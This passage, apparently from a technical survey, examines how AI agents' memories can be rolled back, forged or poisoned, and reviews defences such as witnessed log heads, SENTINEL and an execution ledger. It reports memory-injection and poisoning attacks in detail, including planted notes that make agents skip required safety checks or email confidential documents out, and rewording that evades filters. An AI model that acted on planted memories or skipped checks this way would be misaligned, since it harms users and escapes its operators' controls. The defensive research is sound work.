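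5. **Stop or continue.** If any check fails, or too few witnesses reply, the agent stops and keeps the suspect copy for investigation. If every check succeeds, it adds an entry that records the restart and the nonce, has the witnesses sign the new head, and only then acts.

When witnesses don't reply, the agent can't tell whether the network has failed or an intruder has restored an old log and is blocking the replies. Stopping protects against the intruder, but it is inconvenient during an ordinary network failure.

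The new entry in the last step is meant to keep two copies of the agent from both continuing. Suppose someone starts two copies from the same genuine log of 1,050 entries. Both pass the first four checks. Each then adds a restart entry with its own nonce, so the two logs have different heads. The witnesses sign only one head, and the other copy has to stop. This depends on each copy generating a different nonce. If someone has copied a running machine along with the state of its random-number generator, both copies may produce the same nonce.

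### Failing between two anchors

Collecting signatures from several witnesses takes time, so a designer might have the agent anchor its log head only once every 100 interactions. If the agent's computer fails after 1,050 interactions, the latest witnessed head covers only the first 1,000.

A genuine copy from entry 900 fails the restart check because it is 100 entries too short. A genuine copy from entry 1,000 matches the witnessed head, so the agent accepts it and continues with no memory of the last 50 interactions.

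The result depends on what else survives the failure. In the table, the counter goes up at every interaction, and the intruder can write entries in the correct form.

| Log found at restart | Witnessed head for 1,000 | The same, plus a counter at 1,050 | The same, plus a device holding the head for 1,050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine copy from 900 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Genuine copy from 1,000 | accepted | rejected | rejected |
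| First 1,000 entries genuine, last 50 invented | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Genuine copy from 1,050 | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Even the device that holds the latest head can only stop the agent from accepting a false log. To recover the 50 interactions, the agent needs another copy of them.

An accidental failure at a random moment leaves about 50 interactions unprotected on average. An intruder who can crash the computer would wait until interaction 1,099 and erase the 99 interactions since the last anchor. The agent could reduce the damage by anchoring before every order as well as after every 100 interactions, so that only price queries and other harmless steps go unprotected.

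### A shared log with a trusted counter

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built rollback protection into Omega, a system that runs language-model agents on computers the user doesn't trust. They assume an adversary controls the cloud provider's software, network and storage, and can replay old data. Omega runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor protects from the cloud provider.

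While an agent handles a request, its short-term memory stays inside this protected machine. Its long-term memory goes into a log called AgentStore on the untrusted disk. All the agents in an application share one log and add entries in a single order. Omega attaches a value from a trusted counter to each entry, then encrypts the entry in a way that reveals changes. When an agent reads an entry, Omega decrypts it and checks its integrity and counter value. If someone replaced the whole log with an older copy, the values inside that copy would still be consistent with one another, so detecting the replacement requires comparing the newest entry's value with the counter itself.

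Omega also keeps a tamper-evident log of what the agents do, including calls to tools and other agents. It writes the log in batches to save time, so a crash may lose a batch that hasn't reached the disk, much as the buying agent lost 50 interactions. Omega sends the user the relevant part of the log with each result. A user who keeps it has an outside record of those actions that the cloud provider can't roll back.

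Agent turns in Omega took on average about 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way of separating programs. These figures cover the whole system and don't show how much of the delay comes from the log. Bodea and colleagues ran the tests on a prototype that lacked the internal barriers that are supposed to keep agents away from Omega's own code. They estimate that the barriers would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

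Omega's guarantees depend on the processor, which Bodea and colleagues assume works correctly. They exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Excluding physical attacks is a substantial limitation, because in 2024 and 2025 several academic teams defeated the protections in AMD and Intel server processors with inexpensive equipment, by tampering with a memory module or placing a device between the memory and the processor. Some teams extracted secret keys that the processors use to prove they are genuine. An attacker with such a key could imitate a protected machine and report any counter value.

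Such attacks require physical access to the computer, which a cloud provider's staff have. An agent with a lot at stake should therefore also have a witness outside the cloud sign the head of its log. Someone who breaks the processor's security could still forge new entries, but couldn't roll the log back past the last head the witness signed.

### Comparing five ways to anchor

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several places to put an agent's log head. The paper's own system links an agent's recorded actions in a hash chain, groups them into batches, and builds a hash tree over each batch. It then combines the top of the tree with the previous batch's value and publishes the resulting 32 bytes on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Bayer and colleagues proposed a similar combination of chains and trees in 1992,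 in which a company would chain its own records and a group of outsiders would build trees over the results.

| Where the head goes | What must be trusted | Who can verify the log | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | the agent's operator | the operator | zero |
| A digest signed by the operator | the signing key | holders of the public key | negligible |
| A public transparency log | the log's operator | holders of a proof | low |
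| A timestamping authority | the authority | holders of its certificate | low |
| A blockchain | that the chain stays available | anyone with the entry and proof | medium |

The costs in the table are the researchers' own ratings. They measured only the blockchain, and leave a direct comparison with the other methods to future work. They published 100 anchors on a test network and used the computing charge for each to project prices on two real ones. At the prices they assumed, one anchor costs $6.89 on Ethereum and about a fifth of a cent on a "layer 2" network, which handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. For 100,000 events at one per second, the projected costs are:

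| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The buying agent acts once a minute, so anchoring every 100 interactions would leave gaps of 100 minutes. At these prices, it could anchor each of its 1,000 interactions separately for about $2.30 on a layer 2 network. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave 50 interactions unprotected, though the agent would have to wait for the network to confirm each anchor before relying on it.

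Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether their system detects tampering. They edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions at the last entry, because no later entry depended on it, but adding the hash trees allowed the system to detect them. To test forks, they recorded a second branch separately and compared it with the anchors of the first. They detected the fork at all ten positions with anchoring and at none without it. This result was almost guaranteed, since the second branch had different hashes and no anchors of its own. It confirms that the software works but is little evidence of how well it would detect tampering by a determined attacker.

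Such an attacker might anchor both branches. If one account publishes two anchors for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But the verifier must first know which account belongs to the agent. An operator who gave the purchasing department one account and the auditors another could show each a different log. So even with a blockchain, the department and the auditors have to agree in advance on which account is the agent's.

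Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. They say a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have chosen an auditor. An agent that checks its own memory is closer to the case with a chosen auditor, because its designer can choose the witnesses before it starts. But those witnesses need to compare successive log heads, which an ordinary timestamping authority does not do.

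An anchor does not preserve the log itself. If the agent loses its only copy of the log, the 32 bytes on the blockchain prove that a log existed, but not what it contained. An operator can also delay an anchor until it knows what it wants the log to contain, and can write entries late for as long as the delay lasts. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outsider monitor whether anchors arrive on schedule.

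## Implanted memories and records of what was executed

The false "confirmed" in the buying agent's entry 700 came from a faulty memory writer. An attacker can also create a false entry without breaking into the agent's storage, by getting the agent or one of its plugins to write it. Such an entry, called an implanted memory, reports an event or a piece of reasoning that never took place. Hashes, counters and witnesses then protect it as well as they protect the true entries.

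### How a false entry passes every check

Suppose a supplier sends the buying agent a catalogue containing a sentence designed to end up in the agent's memory. After reading it, the agent saves the note "The purchasing manager has approved this supplier for orders without a quote," although the manager has given no such approval.

A replay shows no fault, because the agent did choose to save that note after reading that catalogue. The count is right, since both the reading and the saving were real interactions. The hashes match because nobody has changed the note since the agent wrote it. The witnesses have signed a log head that covers the note, and there is only one version of the log.

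The raw log also contains the catalogue, correctly recorded as sent by the supplier. The falsehood arises when the agent turns the supplier's sentence into a statement about the manager. If the agent later reads only its notes, it won't see that the claim came from the supplier.

An intruder who controls a plugin with permission to write memories can implant them without getting the agent to read anything. If the plugin adds a pair directly to the interaction log, the log will have one more pair than the number of real actions on a trusted counter. This check doesn't work for notes, because an agent may save none after one interaction and three after the next, so the number of actions doesn't determine how many notes there should be.

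### Facts, instructions and past acts

An implanted memory can be a false fact about the world, a false instruction from someone the agent obeys, or a false report of something the agent did. Each calls for different evidence:

| Implanted note | What could contradict it |
|---|---|
| "This supplier's bolts meet the fire standard." | A laboratory test, or the body that issues the certificates |
| "The manager wants every invoice copied to this address." | The manager, or a protected record of the manager's messages |
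| "I checked this supplier's certificate last week." | A protected record of the checks the agent ran |

A record of the agent's own actions can settle only claims about what the agent did, such as "I checked this supplier's certificate". An attacker can easily get around this by implanting "This supplier is exempt from certificate checks" instead. This memory has the same effect on the agent, but no log of past checks contradicts it.

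### Planting a memory with ordinary questions

An attacker may be able to implant memories in an agent with only an ordinary user's access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA on agents that keep a bank of past cases, each containing a user's request and the agent's reasoning. For each new request, the agent retrieves the most similar cases and uses them as worked examples. All users share one bank. The user's feedback determines whether the agent stores a case, so an attacker can approve cases they created.

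The attack makes the agent confuse two things, such as two patients. Through a series of requests, the attacker leads the agent to reason that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. Eventually the memory bank contains normal-looking questions paired with this false reasoning. When someone later asks for the first patient's prescription, the agent retrieves these cases, follows them and looks up the second patient.

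Dong and colleagues tested shopping, medical-records and question-answering agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to insert a malicious case into memory succeeded, and the agents later produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time.

These cases accurately record the requests the agent received and the reasoning it wrote, so even a perfect log of its behaviour would confirm them. Only the claim about where the data is stored is false. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this version of the attack, but Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over the victim's account.

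### Planting a memory in a document

Other attackers never talk to the agent and control only a web page, email or file that it will read. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways such text can reach long-term memory. The agent may obey a request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems important, summarise a long session, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

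They built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task they checked the agent's memory for the planted content, then opened a new session with a related request and observed whether the agent followed the planted content. Three of their six attack types correspond closely to false facts, instructions and past acts. In the table, "overall" is the product of the two measured rates.

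| What the text planted | OpenClaw: stored | Followed, if stored | Overall | Hermes: stored | Followed, if stored | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27% |
| An explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 4% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26% |

Both agents stored false past successes more readily than explicit instructions but were less likely to act on them. Memory design mattered more than the type of falsehood. Hermes saves material more freely and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to run a search.

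Filters that look for malicious commands in incoming text often miss false facts and false past successes, which contain no commands. Of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested without retraining, the best caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording and 42.5% of those without it. They used only one model. For email, Slack and web tasks, they gave the agent the planted text directly, labelled as untrusted data, whereas a real agent would have fetched it.

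More recent models are also vulnerable. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user that affects a later conversation. They tested six models, using 700 pairings of a document with a planted memory. Some memories were meant to change how the assistant talked, for example by inventing a preference, and others to change how it used its tools.

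When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it stored 99.8% of the planted memories about conversation and 91.5% of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. Storage rates were lower when a separate program decided what to save, at 75.0% and 46.5% for conversations with GPT-5.5.

The researchers then mixed planted memories with harmless ones and began new conversations without the original document. Planted memories about actions came up for 94–98% of related requests but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. When one came up for a related request, the models did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases. With all the stages combined, attacks on actions succeeded for between 3% and 66% of related requests, depending on the model. An agent with a false entry in its memory can therefore behave normally for a long time if nobody makes a related request.

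Telling models not to form memories from documents worked for only some models. With carefully optimised instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the planted memories about conversation, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers optimised the attack against those instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either test.

### From a stored entry to an action

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared how five memory systems handle the same planted instruction. They assembled 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a separate session. In the main experiment, they added the instruction once, to a tool's reply in the first session, and the agent then continued with ordinary work. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one subject area.

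| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which the agent obeyed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the instruction, so most of the variation comes from retrieval. Graphiti keeps full records of sessions but answers searches with short facts about how things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, it had stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned omitted it. When the researchers tailored the instruction's wording to each memory system, the agent obeyed at least once in 30–71% of runs.

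The planted material also spread. When the agent obeyed the instruction, the memory system could save a new entry about what it had done, or rewrite a harmless entry to include the instruction. With A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that contained planted material included these later entries, rising to 63% with the tailored wording. Some of these entries may be accurate. If the buying agent has copied an invoice to a stranger's address, a note that it did so is true and will match any log of its actions. Deleting the original entry leaves this apparent precedent in place. To remove the later entries as well, a designer needs a record of which memories the agent had read when it wrote each new one.

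An entry that an agent has stored but not yet acted on may still be dangerous. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, ran a similar attack on 29 hosted models, in which the planted rule was to send emails to an outside address. When the user asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked the confidential document in 40 runs each. When the user asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 leaked it in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

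Leong also tried removing the tool that lets an agent read its stored memories, which stopped the attack in eight of nine open-weight models. In further tests, three other models without the tool found the planted rule again in the document collection it had come from, and leaked in 32.5–97.5% of runs. Correcting a false memory may therefore achieve little while the agent can still read the memory's source. These experiments used simulated tools and a set-up that all but guaranteed the agent would find the planted document, so the rates don't predict how often such an attack would work in practice.

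### False claims that a check is complete

An agent can save time by not repeating work it remembers doing, and an attacker can exploit this. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA, which plants false notes that a required safety check is already complete. Further notes cite the earlier ones, which makes skipping the check look like established practice. The agent skips the check because its memory records the work as already done, even though none of the notes contains an instruction to skip it.

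The attacker in this study can write to the agent's memory, for instance through a hijacked plugin, but can't change the agent's model or instructions or watch it run. The researchers ran each task once with an empty memory and once after planting the notes. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully the first time and unsafely the second.

The medical-records agent was supposed to validate patient data before importing it. The attack on this agent succeeded in all 50 trials with each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competing evidence, since those agents could see text passages or product listings when they decided, while the medical agent had only its memory.

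They also tested A-MemGuard, a defence that rejects memory entries which conflict with the majority. Agreement between entries is weak evidence when one attacker could have written all of them, and A-MemGuard failed in every trial on the medical agent because the planted notes had become the majority.

Their defence, SENTINEL, passes each memory entry through five filters. The last and most important filter scores the entry for five signs of forgery, including stock phrases, claims of perfect results over many runs, and claims of more past runs than the memory contains. SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate to zero on the medical and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent. Without the last filter, the attack on the medical agent again succeeded every time.

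Comparing the claimed number of runs with the number of stored entries resembles the clock check, but it has no trusted counter. Both numbers come from memory the attacker can write to, so the attacker can make them agree. Karamchandani and colleagues also report a preliminary test in which the attacker knew SENTINEL's patterns and paraphrased the notes to avoid them. The last filter then gave no significant protection.

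### What a signature on an entry shows

FARMA's notes carried labels naming the agent as author, and SENTINEL's simpler filters accepted the labels. Digital signatures would stop a plugin from signing notes with the agent's key, but the plugin could still sign false notes with its own key.

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory system that signs every change to how readily it retrieves an entry. The paper distinguishes four properties: an entry is still there, an authorised party made each change, nobody has tampered with the record, and the entry is true. According to Saidi, cryptography can support the first three but can't establish truth.

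One of Saidi's experiments separates the effect of signatures from the effect of judging the content. Saidi planted 500 false passages aimed at 100 questions. MutMem kept all of them, and a separate detector labelled every one as likely poison. False passages appeared among the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions when the search ignored these labels, and for none when it used them. The improvement came from the detector, while the signatures protected its labels from being altered later. The detector works partly by checking whether several passages from one session open with the same unusual wording, which an attacker could probably learn to avoid.

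*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested signatures against FARMA-style notes. The defence kept only entries with a valid signature from an authorised writer. The hijacked plugin was an authorised writer, so reworded notes still succeeded in 99% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, about the same as with no defence.

Once the company discovers that someone has hijacked the plugin, it can still use signatures to find and remove everything the plugin signed. Signatures also provide more evidence if a program can use its key only in particular circumstances. For example, if a program uses its key only after checking a supplier's certificate, its signature is evidence that it made the check, whereas a signature from a plugin that can sign any text proves only that the plugin wrote the text.

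### A ledger that only the executing code can write

Rahman and Kim's own defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory, is built on this idea. It leaves the agent's ordinary memory unprotected and adds an execution ledger, a separate log of the safety steps that actually ran. Only the ordinary program code that carries out the agent's actions can write to the ledger, not the language model or the plugins, and it adds an entry only when it runs a safety step.

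Each entry in the ledger has five parts,

$$e_i = (a_i,\, x_i,\, s_i,\, p_i,\, m_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the action, $x_i$ is its subject, $s_i$ is the step number, and $p_i$ and $m_i$ link the entries together. The links are keyed hashes, made by a standard method called HMAC with a secret key $k$:

$$m_i = \text{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, p_i), \qquad p_i = m_{i-1}.$$

The first entry uses a fixed starting value for $p_1$. The entries form a hash chain that nobody can extend without the key, though an intruder who gains access to the stored file can still damage it.

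Suppose the buying agent must check a supplier's certificate before ordering, unless it has already done so. An attacker plants a note that it has checked supplier 17. The defence then works as follows:

1. The language model reads the note and proposes to order from supplier 17 without a check.
2. Before acting on the proposal, ordinary code verifies every keyed hash in the ledger. If one is wrong, the code treats the whole ledger as proving nothing.
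3. The code looks for an entry whose action is "check certificate" and whose subject is "supplier 17".
4. If it finds one, it lets the agent skip the check. Otherwise it runs the check, whatever the agent remembers.

The code never reads the planted note, so rewording the note makes no difference. An attacker could create the missing entry by making the agent check supplier 17's certificate, but the designer wanted that check anyway.

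### Reworded forgeries against the ledger

Rahman and Kim tested three agents. One had to validate a source before adding a medical record, one had to verify a claim before answering a question, and one had to confirm with the user before buying something. SENTINEL, in their own reproduction, stopped every forgery written in FARMA's original style. They then used forgeries in plain English that avoided its signals:

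| Model | Successes with no defence | With SENTINEL | With the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Evading SENTINEL took little skill. When the researchers gave a language model the list of signals and asked it to write new forgeries, its first batch included successful ones against every model tested.

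The design almost guarantees the zeros in the last column. The ledger contains no entry for the planted claim, so the code runs the safety step regardless of what the model proposes. The 900 trials confirm that Rahman and Kim connected the parts correctly, but they provide little evidence about attacks on the key or the code.

An agent that always repeats the safety step also scores zero, without a ledger. But a ledger lets the agent skip steps it really has completed. In trials where the step had run earlier, agents with the ledger skipped it in 99–100% of cases, as they did with no defence, while agents following the always-repeat rule never skipped it.

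The researchers also attacked the ledger directly. They wrote an entry without the key, relied on a genuine check of a different subject, and planted a note that the subject was exempt from checking. All three attacks failed. The fake entry and the check of a different subject both succeeded against a simpler version that checked only whether the step had ever run. The exemption note failed because the code responds to the decision to skip, whatever the agent's reason.

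Verifying a ledger of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time one call to GPT-4o-mini takes. Verifying 100,000 entries took 150 milliseconds, because the code recomputed the whole chain each time. The code could avoid most of this work by keeping track of the last verified entry and checking only newer ones. Rahman and Kim measured these times with the ledger in RAM, so they don't include the time needed to save it safely to disk.

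The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and all three models date from 2024. Their age matters more for the undefended results than for the results with the ledger. Newer models might be more or less likely to accept a note that a check is complete, but the code that consults the ledger would work the same way with any of them.

Rahman and Kim predict that the attack will grow more effective as models improve, because stronger models are better at understanding subtle hints. Their evidence is that reworded forgeries succeeded 98% of the time on the two GPT models and 44% on the smaller Llama model. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, since the GPT and Llama models also differ in their training. Pulipaka and colleagues' results don't fit a simple link with capability either, since GPT-5.5 stored far more of the planted memories than Claude Sonnet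 4.6 did.

### How often SENTINEL rejects genuine notes

Karamchandani and colleagues report that SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine notes, while Rahman and Kim report that it blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations. Both false-alarm results can be right, because the groups tested different notes and counted different things.

Karamchandani and colleagues selected 26 of the 326 notes by hand, and the other 300 came from agents working with clean memories. If these are typical of an agent's notes, zero rejections in 326 means the true rejection rate is probably below about 1%. But the researchers chose the phrases that SENTINEL treats as suspicious by studying their own forgeries, and their agents rarely used such phrases in ordinary work.

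Rahman and Kim measured how often an agent could skip a step that had really run. They wrote its genuine notes in three styles, one of which was an audit log worded like a forgery. SENTINEL rejected the notes in that style, so the agent lost a third of its legitimate skips. This 33% loss depends on how many styles they tested. If one genuine note in a hundred were worded like an audit log, the loss would be about 1%. The 50% figure comes from a version of the experiment in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, with only three trials per condition.

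The result from the 326 notes is probably the better guide for an agent that writes informal notes. But companies that handle medical records or payments often want formal audit logs, and SENTINEL would probably reject more of those. A forged note may also match a genuine one word for word. A filter that checks only the wording must then treat both the same way, but the ledger can distinguish them because only one of the events took place.

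### What the ledger leaves unprotected

Rahman and Kim acknowledge that their ledger protects only the decisions that a designer has connected to it. If the buying agent's code consults the ledger before skipping a certificate check, a false note can't cause the agent to skip the check, but it could still lead the agent to pay a higher price or send the order to the wrong factory. A designer has to identify these decisions in advance, which is much harder for an agent with a web browser and a command line than for one that only buys parts.

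The ledger also doesn't show how a step turned out, because an entry, as Rahman and Kim define it, has no field for the result. If the buying agent checked supplier 17's certificate and found it forged, the ledger would still contain an entry for "check certificate" and "supplier 17", and the code would let the agent skip the check next time. A designer should record the result and allow a skip only after a pass. Even then, a check that looks for a certificate without reading it would leave the same entry as a thorough one.

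An old pass can also mislead. Rahman and Kim note that after one entry, the agent can skip the check for that subject indefinitely, even if the facts have changed. Supplier 17's certificate might expire, or the supplier might send a different one. The designer can set a time limit, which requires a trusted clock. The ledger could also store a hash of the certificate, so that a pass applies only to the document the agent examined.

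Recording results makes old copies of the ledger more dangerous. In the original design, an intruder who deletes the newest entries gains nothing, because the agent repeats any check it has no record of. But suppose supplier 17 passed in January and failed in March. An intruder who restores the February ledger brings back the pass and removes the failure, while every keyed hash stays valid. A designer who records failures therefore has to anchor the ledger with an outside party or a trusted counter.

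The protection also ends if an intruder gets the key or can call the code that writes entries. Because the ledger uses a keyed hash, the company can't use it alone to prove to an outsider that the checks took place. Signatures would prove this to an outsider who trusts the code that holds the private key.

Checking for a false instruction requires a different record, because the ledger of safety steps doesn't show whether the purchasing manager asked for invoices to go to a new address. A designer could store the manager's messages in a protected log, written only by the code that receives them after the manager logs in. The agent would then have to find the message behind any instruction it remembers. The designer could also make confirmation a safety step, so that the agent can't send an invoice to a new address until the ledger shows that the manager confirmed the address. Neither method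 helps if the manager approves a fraudulent request without reading it.

False facts are the hardest to deal with, because the agent's memory can contain them even when every record of its behaviour is correct. If supplier 17 lies about a delivery, the agent can only find out by asking the haulier or waiting for the goods.

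## Whether the agent can trust the check itself

The haulier's confirmation that the goods arrived helps the buying agent only if it reaches the agent unaltered and the agent handles it correctly. An intruder who can't change the haulier's records may still be able to change the program that compares them with the agent's memory, or the note where the agent saves the result.

### What every outside check relies on

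Suppose the agent restarts with an old log of 900 entries and asks a witness for the latest log head, which covers 1,000. An intruder who wants the agent to accept the old log has four possible targets:

| Target | What the intruder does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The code that verifies the answer | Makes the comparison succeed every time | The agent accepts any log |
| The key that identifies the witness | Swaps the witness's public key for their own | The agent accepts any head the intruder signs |
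| The channel that carries the answer | Blocks the new answer or delivers an old one | The agent stops, or accepts the old log if it can't tell that the answer is old |
| The memory that holds the verdict | Writes "log verified" | The agent believes it has already checked |

The code and the public key rarely change, so a designer can keep them in storage that nobody can write to while the agent is running. If the witness signs its answers, any change made to them in transit can be detected. An unsigned answer, such as a reading from an ordinary clock, needs a channel that an intruder can't alter. The verdict is harder to protect because the agent produces a new one at every check, so the agent needs storage that it can write to but an intruder can't. The FARMA attack targeted the verdict by planting notes that a safety check was already complete.

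### When the environment writes the whole memory

In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment writes the agent's entire memory, including the verdict of any check. One of the paper's examples is a "static" environment, which ignores the agent's actions and returns the same memory every time. If that memory, $m$, records that a witness has just confirmed the log, the agent finds exactly what it would find after a genuine check, even though there may be no witness and nobody has confirmed anything.

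A deterministic agent chooses $\pi(m)$ in both cases, and a randomized agent draws its action from the same probabilities in both. So no policy can make the agent act differently when the verdict is false. A second check doesn't help, because its result would be one more entry in $m$.

This shows only that a false verdict is possible. Orseau and Ring introduce the static environment to estimate how probable a given memory is, using a weight of $2^{-K(q)}$ for an environment $q$, where $K(q)$ is the length of its shortest program. They compare it with a "copycat" environment that faithfully records the agent's actions. Suppose there are two possible actions and the memory is a random-looking string of $L$ bits. The copycat produces this memory only if the agent chose those $L$ actions, which has probability $2^{-L}$ if every sequence is equally likely. The static environment's program has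 to contain the $L$ bits, so its weight is also about $2^{-L}$. The formula also multiplies the copycat's figure by the copycat's own weight and by a discount for late steps, so it makes the memory more likely to be forged than faithfully recorded.

The comparison depends heavily on treating every sequence of actions as equally likely. An agent that knows its own policy could count only the actions the policy would choose, which would favour the honest record. Orseau and Ring also suggest that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities. Their figures are therefore a weak reason to expect a forgery, but they show that an agent can't dismiss one just because it seems too elaborate.

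### A key in the agent's code

Orseau and Ring hold the agent's code fixed, so the environment can't change it. A designer could therefore put the witness's public key and a program that verifies signatures in the code. The agent could then ignore any stored verdict and verify the witness's signature again at every step. A memory would pass only if it contained a valid signature on the head of its log.

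An environment with unlimited computing time could find the private key, though an intruder with a real computer can't. Limiting the environment's computing power isn't enough, because the environment is everything outside the agent, including the witness, which has the key. The signature is therefore useful only if the part of the environment that writes the agent's memory can't get the key from the witness. The model doesn't divide the environment this way, so a designer has to assume the division.

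With this assumption, the intruder can't invent a memory the witness never signed, but can still roll the agent back to an old signed one, such as its memory of 900 pairs from step 901. Better code wouldn't prevent this, because code that rejected this memory at step 1,001 would also have rejected it at step 901, when it was true.

The agent must therefore receive something besides its memory, such as the reading of a trustworthy watch. Orseau and Ring give their agents a watch in part of the paper, but don't explain how the reading could reach the agent unaltered when the environment writes everything the agent sees. Assuming a trustworthy watch means assuming a channel that the environment can't alter.

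### Keeping a challenge until the answer arrives

An agent without a watch could send the witness a random number as a challenge, like the nonce in the restart check. But this fails if the environment writes the whole memory:

1. At step 1,001, the agent sends the challenge 7314.
2. The witness signs 7314 together with the head for 1,000 pairs.
3. The intruder discards this answer and gives the agent an old memory. In it, the agent had sent the challenge 2086, and the witness had signed 2086 with the head for 900 pairs.
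4. The agent compares the challenge in its memory with the one in the answer. Both are 2086, so it accepts the old log.

The agent has no other record of sending 7314. If it had one small storage cell that the intruder couldn't write to, it would find 7314 there and reject the answer.

The cell can be very small. If a challenge has $b$ bits and the intruder has collected answers to $k$ different challenges, the chance that a new challenge matches one of those $k$ is $k/2^b$. With 10 bits and 100 old answers, this is about 10%. With 128 bits (16 bytes) and a million old answers, it is about $3 \times 10^{-33}$.

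The agent has to protect these 16 bytes only until the answer arrives, perhaps for a second. The witness does the long-term storage, so the agent doesn't need to keep its own log head. An ordinary program would keep the challenge in the computer's working memory, which an intruder who can write only to the disk can't reach. But an intruder who can restore a snapshot of the whole machine, including its working memory, can bring back the old challenge too.

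The agent must also use the verdict before anyone can change it. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment replaces the memory between steps but doesn't interfere with the computation during a step, so the agent should verify the answer and choose its action in the same step. If it verified the log at step 1,002 and placed an order at step 1,003, the intruder could replace the log in between.

A designer could avoid keeping trusted state in the agent by having someone else run the check. The agent would attach the hash of its log to every order, and a payment service that knows the latest hash would refuse an order based on an old log. This prevents a duplicate purchase, but the agent may never find out that its memory is false, because the intruder can leave the refusal out of the agent's next memory.

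### When the code can change too

If an intruder can also alter the code, neither a public key in the code nor the replay is reliable any longer. For any recorded history, there is a policy that would have chosen every action in it, such as a table that lists each recorded action next to the pairs that came before it. An intruder could therefore add an out-of-character purchase to the record and install a policy that would have chosen it.

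In their companion paper, where the environment determines the agent's next policy, Orseau and Ring point out that an environment can single out a particular agent. For every reward-seeking agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. An environment could also rewrite only agents whose code includes a memory check.

In this version of the model, a separate machine still runs the agent's code correctly. In the more extreme version, the environment runs the code, so even unaltered code may give the wrong result. Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who define the agent's initial program, such as its programmers, then have a genuine choice.

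A second program could check the first by comparing its hash with a known value, but someone could alter the second program too. The series of checks has to end with something the agent doesn't check, such as a read-only chip or an outside party. Some processors can sign a hash of the program they have loaded, so an outsider can confirm that the agent is running the right code. This is more useful to the outsider than to the agent, because an altered agent may no longer contain the code that would respond to a warning.

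Orseau and Ring remark that intelligent agents survive in our universe partly thanks to "our protective skulls". A computer's trusted state also depends on physical barriers, and the agent cannot show by its own reasoning that those barriers have held.

### Russell's five-minute world

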